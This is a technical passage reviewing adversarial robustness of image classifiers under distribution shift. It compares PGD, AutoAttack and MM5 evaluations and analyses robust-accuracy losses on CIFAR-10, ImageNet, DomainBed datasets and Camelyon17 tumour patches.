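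| ImageNet | Wong2020Fast | 55.6 → 21.6 | 30.0 → 8.7 | 28.9 → 8.5 | 26.8 → 7.5 | 26.3 → 7.2 |
| ImageNet | Engstrom2019Robustness | 62.5 → 27.2 | 32.9 → 10.1 | 32.6 → 10.2 | 29.8 → 8.7 | 29.2 → 8.4 |
| ImageNet | Salman2020Do_R50 | 64.1 → 27.6 | 39.0 → 12.5 | 37.6 → 12.0 | 35.0 → 10.7 | 34.7 → 10.5 |
| ImageNet | Singh2023Revisiting_ViT-S-ConvStem | 72.6 → 39.8 | 51.4 → 19.8 | 50.6 → 19.4 | 48.5 → 17.7 | 48.1 → 17.5 |

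### A smaller gap in points, a larger error in proportion

For Salman2020Do_R18, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy shrinks from 4.5 points on source images to 2.0 on shifted ones. AutoAttack accuracy falls by a larger proportion, so PGD's relative overstatement (the gap divided by AutoAttack accuracy) rises from 18% to 27%.

| Dataset | Model | Gap, source (points) | Gap, shifted (points) | Overstatement, source | Overstatement, shifted |
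|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wong2020Fast | 3.4 | 2.8 | 7.9% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Engstrom2019Robustness | 3.0 | 2.6 | 6.1% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Huang2020Self | 3.3 | 2.7 | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sehwag2021Proxy_R18 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang2020Improving | 6.3 | 5.6 | 11.2% | 16.1% |
| ImageNet | Salman2020Do_R18 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| ImageNet | Wong2020Fast | 3.7 | 1.5 | 14.1% | 20.8% |
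| ImageNet | Engstrom2019Robustness | 3.7 | 1.7 | 12.7% | 20.2% |
| ImageNet | Salman2020Do_R50 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 12.4% | 19.0% |
| ImageNet | Singh2023Revisiting_ViT-S-ConvStem | 3.3 | 2.3 | 6.9% | 13.1% |

The relative overstatement grows for all ten models, in each case by more than rounding could explain. The gap in points shrinks for nine models. For the tenth, Sehwag2021Proxy_R18, it rises from 3.1 to 3.2, which rounding alone could explain.

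These two patterns distort the measured loss of robust accuracy in opposite directions. For Salman2020Do_R18, PGD overstates the loss in points (20.3, compared with 17.8 under AutoAttack) but slightly understates it as a share of the source value (68%, compared with 70%).

Using PGD instead of AutoAttack also makes more of the fall seem to come from lost clean accuracy. Averaging the two orders of the decomposition attributes 13.1 points to clean accuracy and 4.7 to retention under AutoAttack, but 15.9 and 4.4 under PGD. Clean accuracy is the same in both evaluations, but its term is larger under PGD because the formula multiplies the loss of clean accuracy by retention, which PGD overstates.

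The clean-robust gap is also sometimes misleading in the AutoAttack results. On ImageNet, the gap between clean and AutoAttack accuracy narrows after the shift for all five models. For Salman2020Do_R18, it falls from 27.6 to 13.9 points, while retention drops from 48% to 35%. On CIFAR-10, the gap widens for four models and barely changes for the fifth. Retention falls by 13 to 22 points across all ten models.

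### Is the shift itself responsible?

PGD's relative error may grow simply because robust accuracy is lower, whatever the cause. A limited attack tends to fail on images where a stronger one only barely succeeds. When few images withstand every attack, these borderline images probably make up a larger share of those still classified correctly under PGD.

The source figures for ImageNet fit this explanation. PGD overstates robust accuracy by 6.9% for the Singh model, whose AutoAttack accuracy is 48.1%, but by 12% to 18% for the four models with AutoAttack accuracy between 25% and 35%. After the shift cuts the Singh model's robust accuracy to 17.5%, the overstatement rises to 13.1%.

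PGD's relative error also grew in a test without any shift. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, attacked one CIFAR-10 network at three values of ε. Compared with a stronger attack that tried all nine wrong classes, PGD-20 overstated robust accuracy by a relative 1.0% at ε = 4/255, 7.0% at 8/255 and 11.3% at 12/255. The gap in points also grew, from 0.7 to 4.6, so a larger ε does not have quite the same effect as a shift. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could raise ε on source images until AutoAttack accuracy matched its value on the shifted images, and then compare the relative errors.

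Ten models are too few to establish whether relative error generally rises after a shift. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, all ten would rise by chance once in 1,024 times, but this assumes the models are independent, and their methods come from only seven research teams. Each entry is also a single trained network, and Li and colleagues don't say how they chose the ten. All ten satisfy RobustBench's rules, so they can't be used to predict how defences that mask their gradients would behave.

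Averaging also hides differences between shifts. PGD might do well in fog and badly on artistic renditions, and the combined figure would not show it. If AutoAttack, like PGD, misses a larger share of adversarial examples after a shift, then PGD's true overstatement of robust accuracy grows faster than the table shows.

### A lead that depends on the attack

On shifted CIFAR-10 images, Wang2020Improving leads Sehwag2021Proxy_R18 by 2.5 points under PGD, 0.6 under CW, 0.3 under MM5 and 0.1 under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack lead is ten images in 10,000, so the two models are tied under that attack. On source images, the lead is 3.9 points under PGD and 0.7 under AutoAttack.

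Most of the Wang model's lead under PGD comes from PGD missing more adversarial examples on it than on its rival. After the shift, the attack gap is 5.6 points for the Wang model and 3.2 for the rival. Switching from PGD to CW removes 3.2 points of the Wang model's gap. If CW-100 differs from PGD-100 only in its loss, PGD's main weakness here is its cross-entropy loss.

PGD can also hide a difference between models. On ImageNet source images, Wong2020Fast leads Salman2020Do_R18 by 0.2 points under PGD but by 1.0 under AutoAttack. After the shift, the Salman model leads by 0.8 under PGD and 0.3 under AutoAttack. A reader with only the PGD figures would miss Wong2020Fast's small lead before the shift and see a small lead for the Salman model afterward, when the two are nearly tied under AutoAttack.

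The five models for each dataset still rank in the same order under PGD as under AutoAttack, both on source images and on shifted images. PGD-100 was good enough for a rough ranking of these ordinary adversarially trained networks, but not for a claim that rests on a difference of two or three points.

### How MM5 works

OODRobustBench needs 80 evaluations for each model: one on source images, four on the sets of new images and 75 on corrupted images (15 corruptions at five severities). Li and colleagues used the MM5 attack because it is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack. MM stands for minimum margin, and 5 is the number of wrong classes the attack may try.

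For each image, the attack of Gao and colleagues proceeds as follows:

1. It ranks the wrong classes by the probability that the model gives them on the unmodified image, and keeps the top five.
2. It takes the first of these as its target t and runs 20 steps of gradient ascent on −(z_y − z_t), the negative of the margin between the true class's logit and the target's. It halves the step size when progress stalls, by the same rules as APGD.
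3. If the model now gives a wrong label, it stops. Otherwise it returns to the original image and tries the next target.

The margin is a better guide than cross-entropy because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. Suppose the model assigns 0.40 to the true class and 0.45 to a rival for one altered image, while for another it assigns 0.30 to the true class and spreads the rest evenly over nine rivals. Cross-entropy is higher for the second image, but the model misclassifies only the first.

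Gao and colleagues ran an attack with 20 fixed steps on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to compare this plain margin with AutoAttack's DLR loss, which rescales it. The attack succeeded on 5,219 images with the plain margin and 5,078 with DLR. It succeeded on 143 images only with the plain margin and on two only with DLR. The plain margin doesn't need rescaling for large logits because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, which stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant. Unlike DLR, the plain margin also works with two classes.

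The factor of 32 depends on the version of AutoAttack. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a fairly small network, MM5 took 182 seconds. AutoAttack took 3,885 seconds with untargeted versions of APGD-DLR and FAB, about 21 times as long, and 5,970 seconds with the targeted versions, about 33 times as long. Standard AutoAttack uses the targeted versions, so 32 is a fair figure for this network. In Gao and colleagues' other tests, the targeted AutoAttack took 22 to 43 times as long as MM5. If shifted images took as long as source images, 80 evaluations of the ResNet-18 would take about 133 hours with the targeted AutoAttack and 4 hours with MM5.

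### How closely MM5 agrees with AutoAttack

Li and colleagues compared the two attacks on source images for all publicly available RobustBench models in three settings: CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit, CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit (which bounds the overall size of the change) and ImageNet with an ℓ∞ limit. The mean difference was 0.16 points (standard deviation 0.32). MM5 overstated the robust accuracy of two models more noticeably, so Li and colleagues evaluated those two with MM+, a slower version with 100 steps and nine targets.

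A standard deviation twice the mean implies that the gap is much larger than 0.16 points for some models, so MM5 isn't precise enough to rank two models half a point apart. The agreement also varies with the dataset. In Gao and colleagues' tests, MM5 came within about 0.2 points of the targeted AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy was 48.69% under MM5 and 47.36% under the targeted AutoAttack.

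The check on shifted images covers the ten models. Their MM5 accuracy exceeds their AutoAttack accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points, with an average of 0.23, compared with 0.32 on source images. In relative terms, though, the average excess roughly doubles, from 0.9% to 1.7%, and it reaches 4% for the ImageNet model Wong2020Fast. Rounding affects differences this small, but MM5 seems to show the same pattern as PGD on a much smaller scale.

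### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies test attacks and shifts separately. *Generalist++* (2025) measures accuracy on corrupted CIFAR images without an attack. The toolkit *EasyRobust* (2025) runs AutoAttack on the standard test set and scores models on seven shifted ImageNet datasets in a different benchmark. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) also tests AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 and corrupted images in separate experiments. A model's results on separate tests don't determine how many shifted images it would classify correctly under attack.

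Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, report both PGD and AutoAttack accuracy on target images. Their models have already trained on unlabelled images from the target domain, so the results don't apply directly to a domain that a model has never seen. In pilot experiments with five adaptation methods, they found that adding ordinary adversarial training improved robust accuracy on the target only a little and considerably reduced clean accuracy. They attribute this to the missing target labels, without which training the model to give the same answer on clean and attacked images can shift correct clean predictions towards wrong ones.

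Desale, Mishra and Sinha (2026), in *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, also adapt models to unlabelled target images, and their main comparison uses PGD-20 at ε = 2/255. In one test, the labelled images are photographs and the target images are art. PGD accuracy there is 63.0% for adaptation with TRADES and 59.0% for adaptation with plain adversarial training, and clean accuracy is almost equal at 82.0% and 82.1%. This 4-point lead is larger than the 2.5-point lead that nearly vanished between the Wang and Sehwag models, and PGD's error tends to be smaller at a small ε. The lead may therefore well survive AutoAttack, though PGD accuracy alone cannot confirm that.

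## Robust accuracy on four sets of unseen image domains

The ten models that Li and colleagues attacked came from a leaderboard, so they differ in architecture, training data and training method. Alhamoud and colleagues had held more of these factors constant in experiments from 2022 and 2023. They trained the same network in three ways on four image collections, then measured its accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack on domains absent from its training data.

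### Four datasets and three ways of training

The collections belong to DomainBed, a standard test suite for domain generalization, which is the task of training on several domains so that a model also works on a new one. Each collection has four domains with the same classes:

- PACS has about 10,000 images of seven classes, such as dogs, guitars and houses, as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.
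- OfficeHome has about 15,600 images of 65 kinds of everyday object, as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.
- VLCS has about 10,700 photographs of five classes from four older research collections. The domains differ in how their makers chose and framed the pictures.
- TerraIncognita has about 24,800 pictures of wild animals in ten classes. Automatic cameras took them at four places, and each place is a domain.

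The usual DomainBed procedure trains on three domains, tests on the fourth, and averages the results over the four choices of test domain. It selects the final model using held-out images from the training domains.

All the networks are ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet classification. The standard models were then trained on clean source images only. PGD training weighted the losses on clean and PGD-attacked images equally. TRADES training gave its penalty a weight of 3 (1/λ in the earlier formula). The attack limit was ε = 2/255 in both training and testing, a quarter of the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

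The table gives mean accuracy over four training seeds, in percent. Each arrow goes from source to target images.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Standard | 94.69 → 80.24 | 1.56 → 0.34 | 3.96 → 1.16 |
| PACS | PGD | 92.83 → 75.29 | 76.00 → 56.69 | 78.12 → 55.82 |
| PACS | TRADES | 91.16 → 72.32 | 79.89 → 57.96 | 79.70 → 57.63 |
| OfficeHome | Standard | 77.08 → 58.88 | 0.03 → 0.00 | 0.40 → 0.56 |
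| OfficeHome | PGD | 72.04 → 52.19 | 52.32 → 34.03 | 52.81 → 34.51 |
| OfficeHome | TRADES | 69.12 → 48.47 | 54.52 → 35.79 | 56.14 → 36.11 |
| VLCS | Standard | 84.34 → 74.55 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| VLCS | PGD | 79.70 → 69.15 | 58.76 → 47.12 | 60.02 → 46.73 |
| VLCS | TRADES | 78.58 → 69.36 | 63.01 → 52.78 | 63.30 → 53.27 |
| TerraIncognita | Standard | 86.72 → 44.10 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
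| TerraIncognita | PGD | 71.62 → 27.53 | 52.85 → 3.96 | 56.05 → 5.59 |
| TerraIncognita | TRADES | 69.81 → 25.27 | 58.64 → 5.49 | 59.38 → 7.84 |

### How much of the loss comes from clean accuracy

The next table applies the earlier two-term split to the PGD-trained models under AutoAttack. Alhamoud and colleagues do not report these figures, which are calculated from the published means. The clean-accuracy and retention terms come from changing clean accuracy first, with retention held at its source value. The last column gives the clean-accuracy term with retention held at its target value instead.

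| Dataset | Clean-robust gap | Retention | Fall in robust accuracy | Clean-accuracy term | Retention term | Clean-accuracy term, other order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 16.8 → 18.6 | 82% → 75% | 19.3 | 14.4 | 4.9 | 13.2 |
| OfficeHome | 19.7 → 18.2 | 73% → 65% | 18.3 | 14.4 | 3.9 | 12.9 |
| VLCS | 20.9 → 22.0 | 74% → 68% | 11.6 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 18.8 → 23.6 | 74% → 14% | 48.9 | 32.5 | 16.4 | 6.3 |

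On PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, most of the lost robust accuracy comes from images that the model now gets wrong without any attack, whether the drop in clean accuracy or the drop in retention is counted first. Retention falls by only 6 to 8 percentage points. A classifier with higher clean accuracy on the new domain and the same retention would recover more robust accuracy on these datasets than a better defence would.

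On TerraIncognita, by contrast, clean accuracy and retention both fall sharply. At a new camera location, the PGD-trained model classifies about 28 of every 100 clean images correctly, and only 4 of those are still classified correctly under AutoAttack. If clean accuracy had fallen but retention had stayed at 74%, robust accuracy would be about 20%. If only retention had fallen, it would be about 10%. Either loss alone would have been severe, but the split between them depends almost entirely on the order of the calculation. The clean-accuracy term is 32.5 points if it is calculated first and 6.3 if it is calculated second. Reporting both losses is therefore safer than saying which caused the fall.

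The clean-robust gap barely reflects this collapse. It widens by less than 5 points on TerraIncognita, and on OfficeHome it narrows even though retention falls.

It is unclear why the model's correct predictions on TerraIncognita are so fragile. They may lie close to a decision boundary because the new backgrounds and lighting leave the model with weak evidence for any class. The model is not giving every image the same label, since its retention would then be 1.

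Averaging across target domains adds some uncertainty to all these ratios. Suppose a model scores 60% clean and 45% robust on one target domain, and 20% and 5% on another. Its retention is 75% on the first and 25% on the second, for an average of 50%, but the ratio of the average accuracies is 62.5%. Published means for each target domain would avoid this problem.

### AutoAttack accuracy above PGD accuracy

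In four of the 16 comparisons for adversarially trained models, accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD.

| Dataset | Training | Images | AutoAttack | PGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | PGD | Target | 56.69 | 55.82 | 0.87 |
| VLCS | PGD | Target | 47.12 | 46.73 | 0.39 |
| PACS | TRADES | Target | 57.96 | 57.63 | 0.33 |
| PACS | TRADES | Source | 79.89 | 79.70 | 0.19 |

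If PGD and AutoAttack were run on the same images and networks, a difference of 0.87 points would mean that, out of every 10,000 images, PGD succeeded on 87 where all four parts of AutoAttack failed, plus one more for each image where only AutoAttack succeeded. One of those four parts, APGD-CE, is a form of PGD. An ordinary PGD run can succeed on a few images where APGD-CE fails because of a lucky starting point, but it's hard to see how this could happen on nearly 1% of all images.

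In a separate study on the same kind of data, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models* (2023), Zou and Liu trained ResNet-50s on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome with two forms of adversarial training at ε = 4/255. On unseen domains, accuracy was 0.1 to 1.2 points higher under 20-step PGD than under AutoAttack in all six comparisons. The true gap at 2/255 is probably smaller, so a small inconsistency between the two evaluations could reverse its sign.

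The most likely explanation is that the two attacks ran on different images. AutoAttack is slow, so evaluators often run it on only a sample. Alhamoud and colleagues don't say how many images they attacked or how many PGD steps they used for testing, so readers can't confirm this from the paper. The two figures could also come from different trained networks or from attacks with different settings.

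Alhamoud and colleagues mention no subset in the instructions published with their code. In those instructions, the training attack takes 10 steps by default, whereas the paper gives 5. At the default step size of ε/4, a pixel value needs eight steps to get from one edge of its permitted range to the other, so 5 steps are too few to cross the whole range. The number of steps affects how strong the training was, but it doesn't explain the reversals. If the test attack also had only 5 or 10 steps, PGD should have been weaker and accuracy under it higher.

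Zou and Liu's own results also contain reversals, though at very low accuracies. For six of the seven existing methods they tested on PACS, accuracy was slightly higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. For one method, it was 0.3% under AutoAttack and 0.0% under PGD. These differences don't change the conclusion that the models have almost no robustness, but they again suggest that the PGD and AutoAttack columns may not come from the same test.

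### Sampling error

A sample of test images gives an estimate of the accuracy on the full set. If an evaluator attacks n images chosen at random and finds a robust accuracy of R, the standard error of that estimate is about

SE = √( R(1 − R) / n )

This is the usual binomial formula for a proportion. With R = 0.56 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.6 points, so an approximate 95% interval is ±3.1 points (1.96 standard errors). With 10,000 images, the interval is ±1.0 point. The same calculation applies to the 1,000 ImageNet images in the 2020 re-test by Croce and Hein.

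Suppose that PGD ran on the full PACS target set and AutoAttack on one random sample of 1,000 images, and that true accuracy was half a point lower under AutoAttack, as expected. To produce the published reversal of 0.87 points, the AutoAttack figure would have to be about 1.4 points too high, which is less than one standard error. If the attacks ran on separate samples of 1,000 images each, the margin of error for their difference would be √2 times larger, or about ±4.4 points.

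Repeating the test with four training seeds halves the sampling error of the mean only if each run uses a new random sample of images. If all four runs use the same 1,000 images, an unusually easy sample raises every result, so the results can agree across seeds even though they are all too high.

Attacking the same images with both methods makes the comparison much more precise, because images that give the same result under both attacks drop out. Let a be the number of images on which only PGD succeeds and b the number on which only AutoAttack succeeds. The attack gap and its standard error are then

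gap = (b − a) / n

SE = √( a + b − (b − a)²/n ) / n

With n = 1,000, a = 2 and b = 12, the gap is 1.0 point, with an interval of about ±0.7. Two unrelated samples of that size couldn't detect such a gap. An evaluator who can run AutoAttack on only 1,000 images should therefore measure the attack gap by running PGD on the same images, even if they already have a PGD result for the full test set.

The PGD results on TerraIncognita are less ambiguous. In relative terms, PGD overstates the robust accuracy of the PGD-trained model by 6% on source images and 41% on target images. For TRADES, the overstatement rises from 1% to 43%. Li and colleagues' figures show a change in the same direction for all ten of their models, though unmatched samples could account for part of the size of the increases on TerraIncognita.

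### Does source robustness carry over?

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that models that are more robust in the source domain are consistently more robust in the target domain. They suggest improving a model's robustness on source validation images as one way to make it more robust in other domains.

Their table supports this for the ranking of training methods within a dataset. Standard training leaves almost no robust accuracy in either domain. TRADES beats PGD training under AutoAttack on all four source sets and all four target sets. The size of its lead is less consistent between source and target. It shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.3 on PACS and from 5.8 to 1.5 on TerraIncognita, but grows from 4.3 to 5.7 on VLCS. The 1.3-point lead on PACS is small compared with the variation between training seeds, so that result alone would be weak evidence.

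Source robustness is a much weaker predictor of a model's absolute robustness on the new domain. The PGD-trained models for OfficeHome and TerraIncognita have almost the same robust accuracy on source images, 52.3% and 52.9%, but 34.0% and 4.0% on target images. The share of source robust accuracy that remains on the target is 80% for VLCS, 75% for PACS, 65% for OfficeHome and 7% for TerraIncognita. It is reasonable to say that robustness "transfers" for the first three datasets, but not for TerraIncognita, where almost all of it is lost.

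Three training methods are also too few to establish a general relation between source and shifted robustness, and one of the three produces no robustness that could transfer. Li and colleagues later found a strong correlation across 706 models.

Zou and Liu also found that models with good clean accuracy on new domains aren't necessarily robust. They tested existing domain generalization methods, including some designed to learn features common to all source domains. On PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, none kept more than 3% accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 4/255. Adversarial training on the source domains raised accuracy under this attack to 48.1% on PACS, 42.6% on VLCS and 30.2% on OfficeHome.

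Their second method, RDANN, also trains the network to make the source domains hard to tell apart by their losses under attack. Under AutoAttack, it scored 43.9% on VLCS, compared with 41.8% for adversarial training alone, but 27.4% on OfficeHome, compared with 29.8%. The two methods were almost level on PACS. Most of the gain therefore comes from adversarial training itself.

### Clean accuracy on a new domain

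Alhamoud and colleagues find that robust training does not help on an unseen domain when the network gets no further training. Earlier studies of transfer learning had found that adversarially trained networks often reach higher clean accuracy than standard ones after further training on a new task.

In their table, standard training has the highest clean target accuracy on every dataset. PGD training lowers it by 5.0 points on PACS, 6.7 on OfficeHome, 5.4 on VLCS and 16.6 on TerraIncognita. The losses on source images are somewhat smaller, at 1.9, 5.0, 4.6 and 15.1 points respectively. TRADES usually lowers clean target accuracy further, although on VLCS it scores 0.2 points above PGD training.

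The result applies to two standard forms of adversarial training at small values of ε. Some researchers have adapted the training attack to raise clean accuracy on new domains. Zou and Liu tested two such methods on PACS and found that PGD accuracy was 0.7% for MAT and 0.1% for LDAT. Adversarial training designed to raise clean accuracy on new domains does not necessarily make a model robust to ordinary pixel attacks.

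Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, give a toy example in which robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for success on a new domain. All natural inputs from both domains lie on a thin surface inside a much larger space, but an attacker can push an input off that surface. Making a model better or worse away from the surface can therefore change its robustness without changing any prediction on natural data from either domain.

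Xu and colleagues argue that the transfer results are better explained by regularization, which limits the complexity of the function the network can learn. Adversarial training can impose such a limit, but so can penalizing large weights. They prove that a tighter limit lowers an upper bound on the difference between target loss and source loss. The bound covers only this difference, so a model with a very tight limit may do about equally badly in both domains. Their main experiments also allow further training on target data, so they explain the earlier transfer findings more directly than they explain the PACS results.

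*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts In Bioacoustics* (Heinrich, Rauch and Sick, 2025) reports that adversarial training benefits classifiers of bird sounds. The task and networks differ too much from those in the PACS experiments for a direct comparison, but the result is a reason not to extend the negative finding to every kind of data.

### Can image similarity predict the loss?

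Alhamoud and colleagues tested whether visually distant domains reduce a model's robustness most, which could help predict the most damaging domains before running any attack. They measured distance with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from two image collections. A higher FID means the collections are less similar. They also used R-FID, a variant designed to be more robust.

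They did not compare these distances with PGD or AutoAttack accuracy. Instead they used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up has at most p_B under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the answer provably cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

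where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this certified radius is 0.64. A related method gives similar guarantees against rotation, scaling and other deformations, with the radius measured in the size of the deformation.

On PACS, Alhamoud and colleagues held out each of the four domains in turn and compared its FID with the drop in average certified radius from source to target. Photographs were the most distant domain by both FID (34.3) and R-FID (87.7). Yet the certified radius carried over best to photographs, and for translation it was 0.1 higher than on the source domains. They conclude that visual similarity does not predict how well robustness carries over.

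The photographs are a clear counterexample to a simple rule, but they may be a special case because the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which consists largely of photographs. The networks had therefore trained on photographs even when the PACS source domains included none, and an FID computed from PACS alone does not account for this. Four target domains also give only four data points for each deformation. Even a perfect ordering of four points would arise by chance one time in 24, so this design could hardly establish a relation or rule one out.

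Distance does predict robustness in a simpler experiment. Zou and Liu used RotatedMNIST, which contains handwritten digits rotated by 0° to 75° in steps of 15°. They trained on five of the six angles and tested on the other, with ε = 0.1. The accuracies below are for RDANN under PGD-20.

| Test angle | Average distance from the training angles | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 45° | 90.8% |
| 15° | 33° | 94.7% |
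| 30° | 27° | 95.3% |
| 45° | 27° | 95.6% |
| 60° | 33° | 95.5% |
| 75° | 45° | 89.0% |

Accuracy is lowest at the two ends, where the model has to extrapolate beyond the angles it has seen. Zou and Liu derive the same pattern in a two-class model. The classes are clouds of points with spread σ around μ and −μ, and three domains differ only in that μ turns by 0, α and 2α. A linear classifier gives each point a label according to which side of a flat boundary it lies on. If θ is the angle between the classifier's direction and the test domain's μ, its accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size ε is

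R = Φ( ( ‖μ‖ cos θ − ε ) / σ )

Training on the two outer domains gives a direction halfway between them, which matches the middle domain, so θ = 0. Training on two neighbouring domains and testing on the third gives θ = 1.5α. With ‖μ‖ = 2, σ = 1, ε = 0.5 and α = 30°, clean accuracy is 97.7% on the middle domain and 92.1% on an outer one. Robust accuracy is 93.3% and 82.0% respectively, so retention falls from 95% to 89%. The shift reduces both clean accuracy and retention because it moves some points across the boundary and others closer to it.

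The two sets of findings are compatible. In RotatedMNIST, the distance measures the one property that changes. FID combines differences in colour, texture, shape and content into one number, and perhaps only some of those differences affect a model's robustness. A better distance measure might predict the loss on PACS, but the RotatedMNIST results alone are not enough to conclude that.

### PACS results without AutoAttack

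An earlier workshop version of the study shows how misleading an unchecked PGD result can be. In that version, Alhamoud and colleagues evaluated their models only with PGD-20, at limits up to 32/255. On PACS target images at ε = 8/255, they reported 40.29% robust accuracy for the standard model and 73.54% for the adversarially trained one. In the revised paper, the standard model has 1.16% PGD accuracy even at the smaller limit of 2/255.

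True robust accuracy can't rise when ε grows, because every change within 2/255 is also within 8/255. The models in the two versions were trained separately, but ordinary differences between training runs are very unlikely to raise accuracy from 1% at 2/255 to 40% at 8/255. The 0.3% PGD accuracy of Zou and Liu's standard model on PACS at 4/255 is consistent with the revised figure.

The earlier robust model's clean accuracy on PACS is also suspicious, at only 0.2 points below the standard model's. Training at 2/255 lowered clean accuracy by 5.0 points in the revised version, and training at 8/255 should lower it more. An attack that changed the images much less than intended, in both training and testing, would explain both results, because it would cause few errors and barely affect training. This explanation is an inference from the numbers. Adding AutoAttack would have exposed an error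 confined to the PGD code, but not an error in how the program scaled the images or ε for every attack.

In *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation*, Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues (2023) also tested robustness on PACS without AutoAttack. They used an image generator to make training pictures that lie between domains, for example by turning a painting of a dog into a cartoon. They trained on photographs, art and cartoons, then attacked sketches using FGSM with different perturbation sizes and PGD with different numbers of iterations. Their models were more accurate under attack than models trained with ordinary image changes or with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images.

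These curves don't show how robust the models are to a stronger attack. None of the compared methods uses adversarial training, and in Zou and Liu's tests, models trained without it lost nearly all their accuracy on PACS at ε = 4/255. Higher accuracy under a weak attack can come from better clean accuracy, larger margins around the correct predictions, or gradients that make the attack less effective. The new method raises average clean accuracy over the four PACS target domains from 85.5% to 88.5%, so some of its lead under attack may come from that gain rather than from robustness. One variant also uses a text description of the target domain to generate its training images, so sketches are not a fully unseen domain for that model. Reporting retention at a stated ε, with AutoAttack on the same sketches, would separate these explanations.

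## Tumour detection in an unseen hospital

On PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, adversarially trained models lost robust accuracy mostly because they got more images wrong without any attack. By contrast, when Alhamoud and colleagues trained the same kind of model to detect tumours, clean accuracy fell by only 4 points in a new hospital, but robust accuracy fell by 22. Results also varied more between training runs in the new hospital than in the old ones, which makes it harder to tell which training method is better.

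### Tissue patches from five hospitals

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, has 455,954 small images, called patches, from 50 slides of lymph node tissue. Five hospitals provided the slides, which come from patients whose breast cancer might have spread. Each patch measures 96 × 96 pixels, and the classifier has to decide whether the central 32 × 32 pixels contain any tumour. Half the test patches do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

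Laboratories stain tissue to make its structure visible, and the resulting colours differ between hospitals. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found that staining was the main difference between hospitals in similar datasets, though patients and scanning equipment can differ too. The standard split uses three hospitals for training, one for validation and one for the final test. Alhamoud and colleagues trained on four hospitals and tested on the fifth, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with results on the standard split.

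### Clean accuracy gives little warning

The attack limit was again ε = 2/255 in training and testing. The table gives means and standard deviations over training runs, in percent.

| Training | Images | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Source hospitals | 97.48 ± 0.10 | 0.44 ± 0.40 | 1.10 ± 0.26 |
| Standard | Unseen hospital | 93.56 ± 2.51 | 0.10 ± 0.17 | 0.88 ± 0.75 |
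| PGD | Source hospitals | 95.31 ± 0.16 | 83.33 ± 1.80 | 84.23 ± 1.38 |
| PGD | Unseen hospital | 91.41 ± 1.78 | 61.04 ± 4.53 | 62.50 ± 2.66 |
| TRADES | Source hospitals | 93.59 ± 0.18 | 85.86 ± 1.11 | 85.89 ± 0.99 |
| TRADES | Unseen hospital | 90.49 ± 1.75 | 67.58 ± 3.97 | 66.31 ± 7.69 |

For the PGD-trained model, retention under AutoAttack falls from 87.4% to 66.8%. The two-term split of the 22.3-point fall in robust accuracy is

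clean-accuracy term = 0.874 × (95.31 − 91.41) = 3.4

retention term = 91.41 × (0.8743 − 0.6678) = 18.9

The other order gives 2.6 and 19.7 points. Lost retention therefore accounts for 85% or 88% of the loss, so the order hardly matters. For TRADES, it accounts for 15 or 16 of the 18 points lost. The clean-robust gap barely moved on TerraIncognita, but it is a good indicator here, widening from 12 to 30 points for the PGD-trained model.

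With only two classes, a robust accuracy of 61% is also a weaker result than it seems, because a model that answered "tumour" for every patch would score 50% on a balanced test set. The PGD-trained model is 33 points above this level in the source hospitals and 11 points above it in the unseen one.

The two-class model of Zou and Liu gives a rough estimate of how much robust accuracy should fall when patches move closer to the decision boundary. Let m be the patches' mean distance from the boundary and e the distance that the attack can move them, both in standard deviations. Then

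A = Φ(m), R = Φ(m − e)

The source figures give m = 1.68 and e = 0.71. In the unseen hospital, clean accuracy of 91.41% corresponds to m = 1.37. If e stayed the same, robust accuracy would be about 74%, but the measured value is 61%. Under this model, about 9 points of the loss come from patches moving closer to the boundary, and the other 13 come from the attack becoming stronger relative to the spread of distances. For TRADES, the same calculation gives 81%, and the measured value is 68%. These figures are rough because real distances may not be normally distributed.

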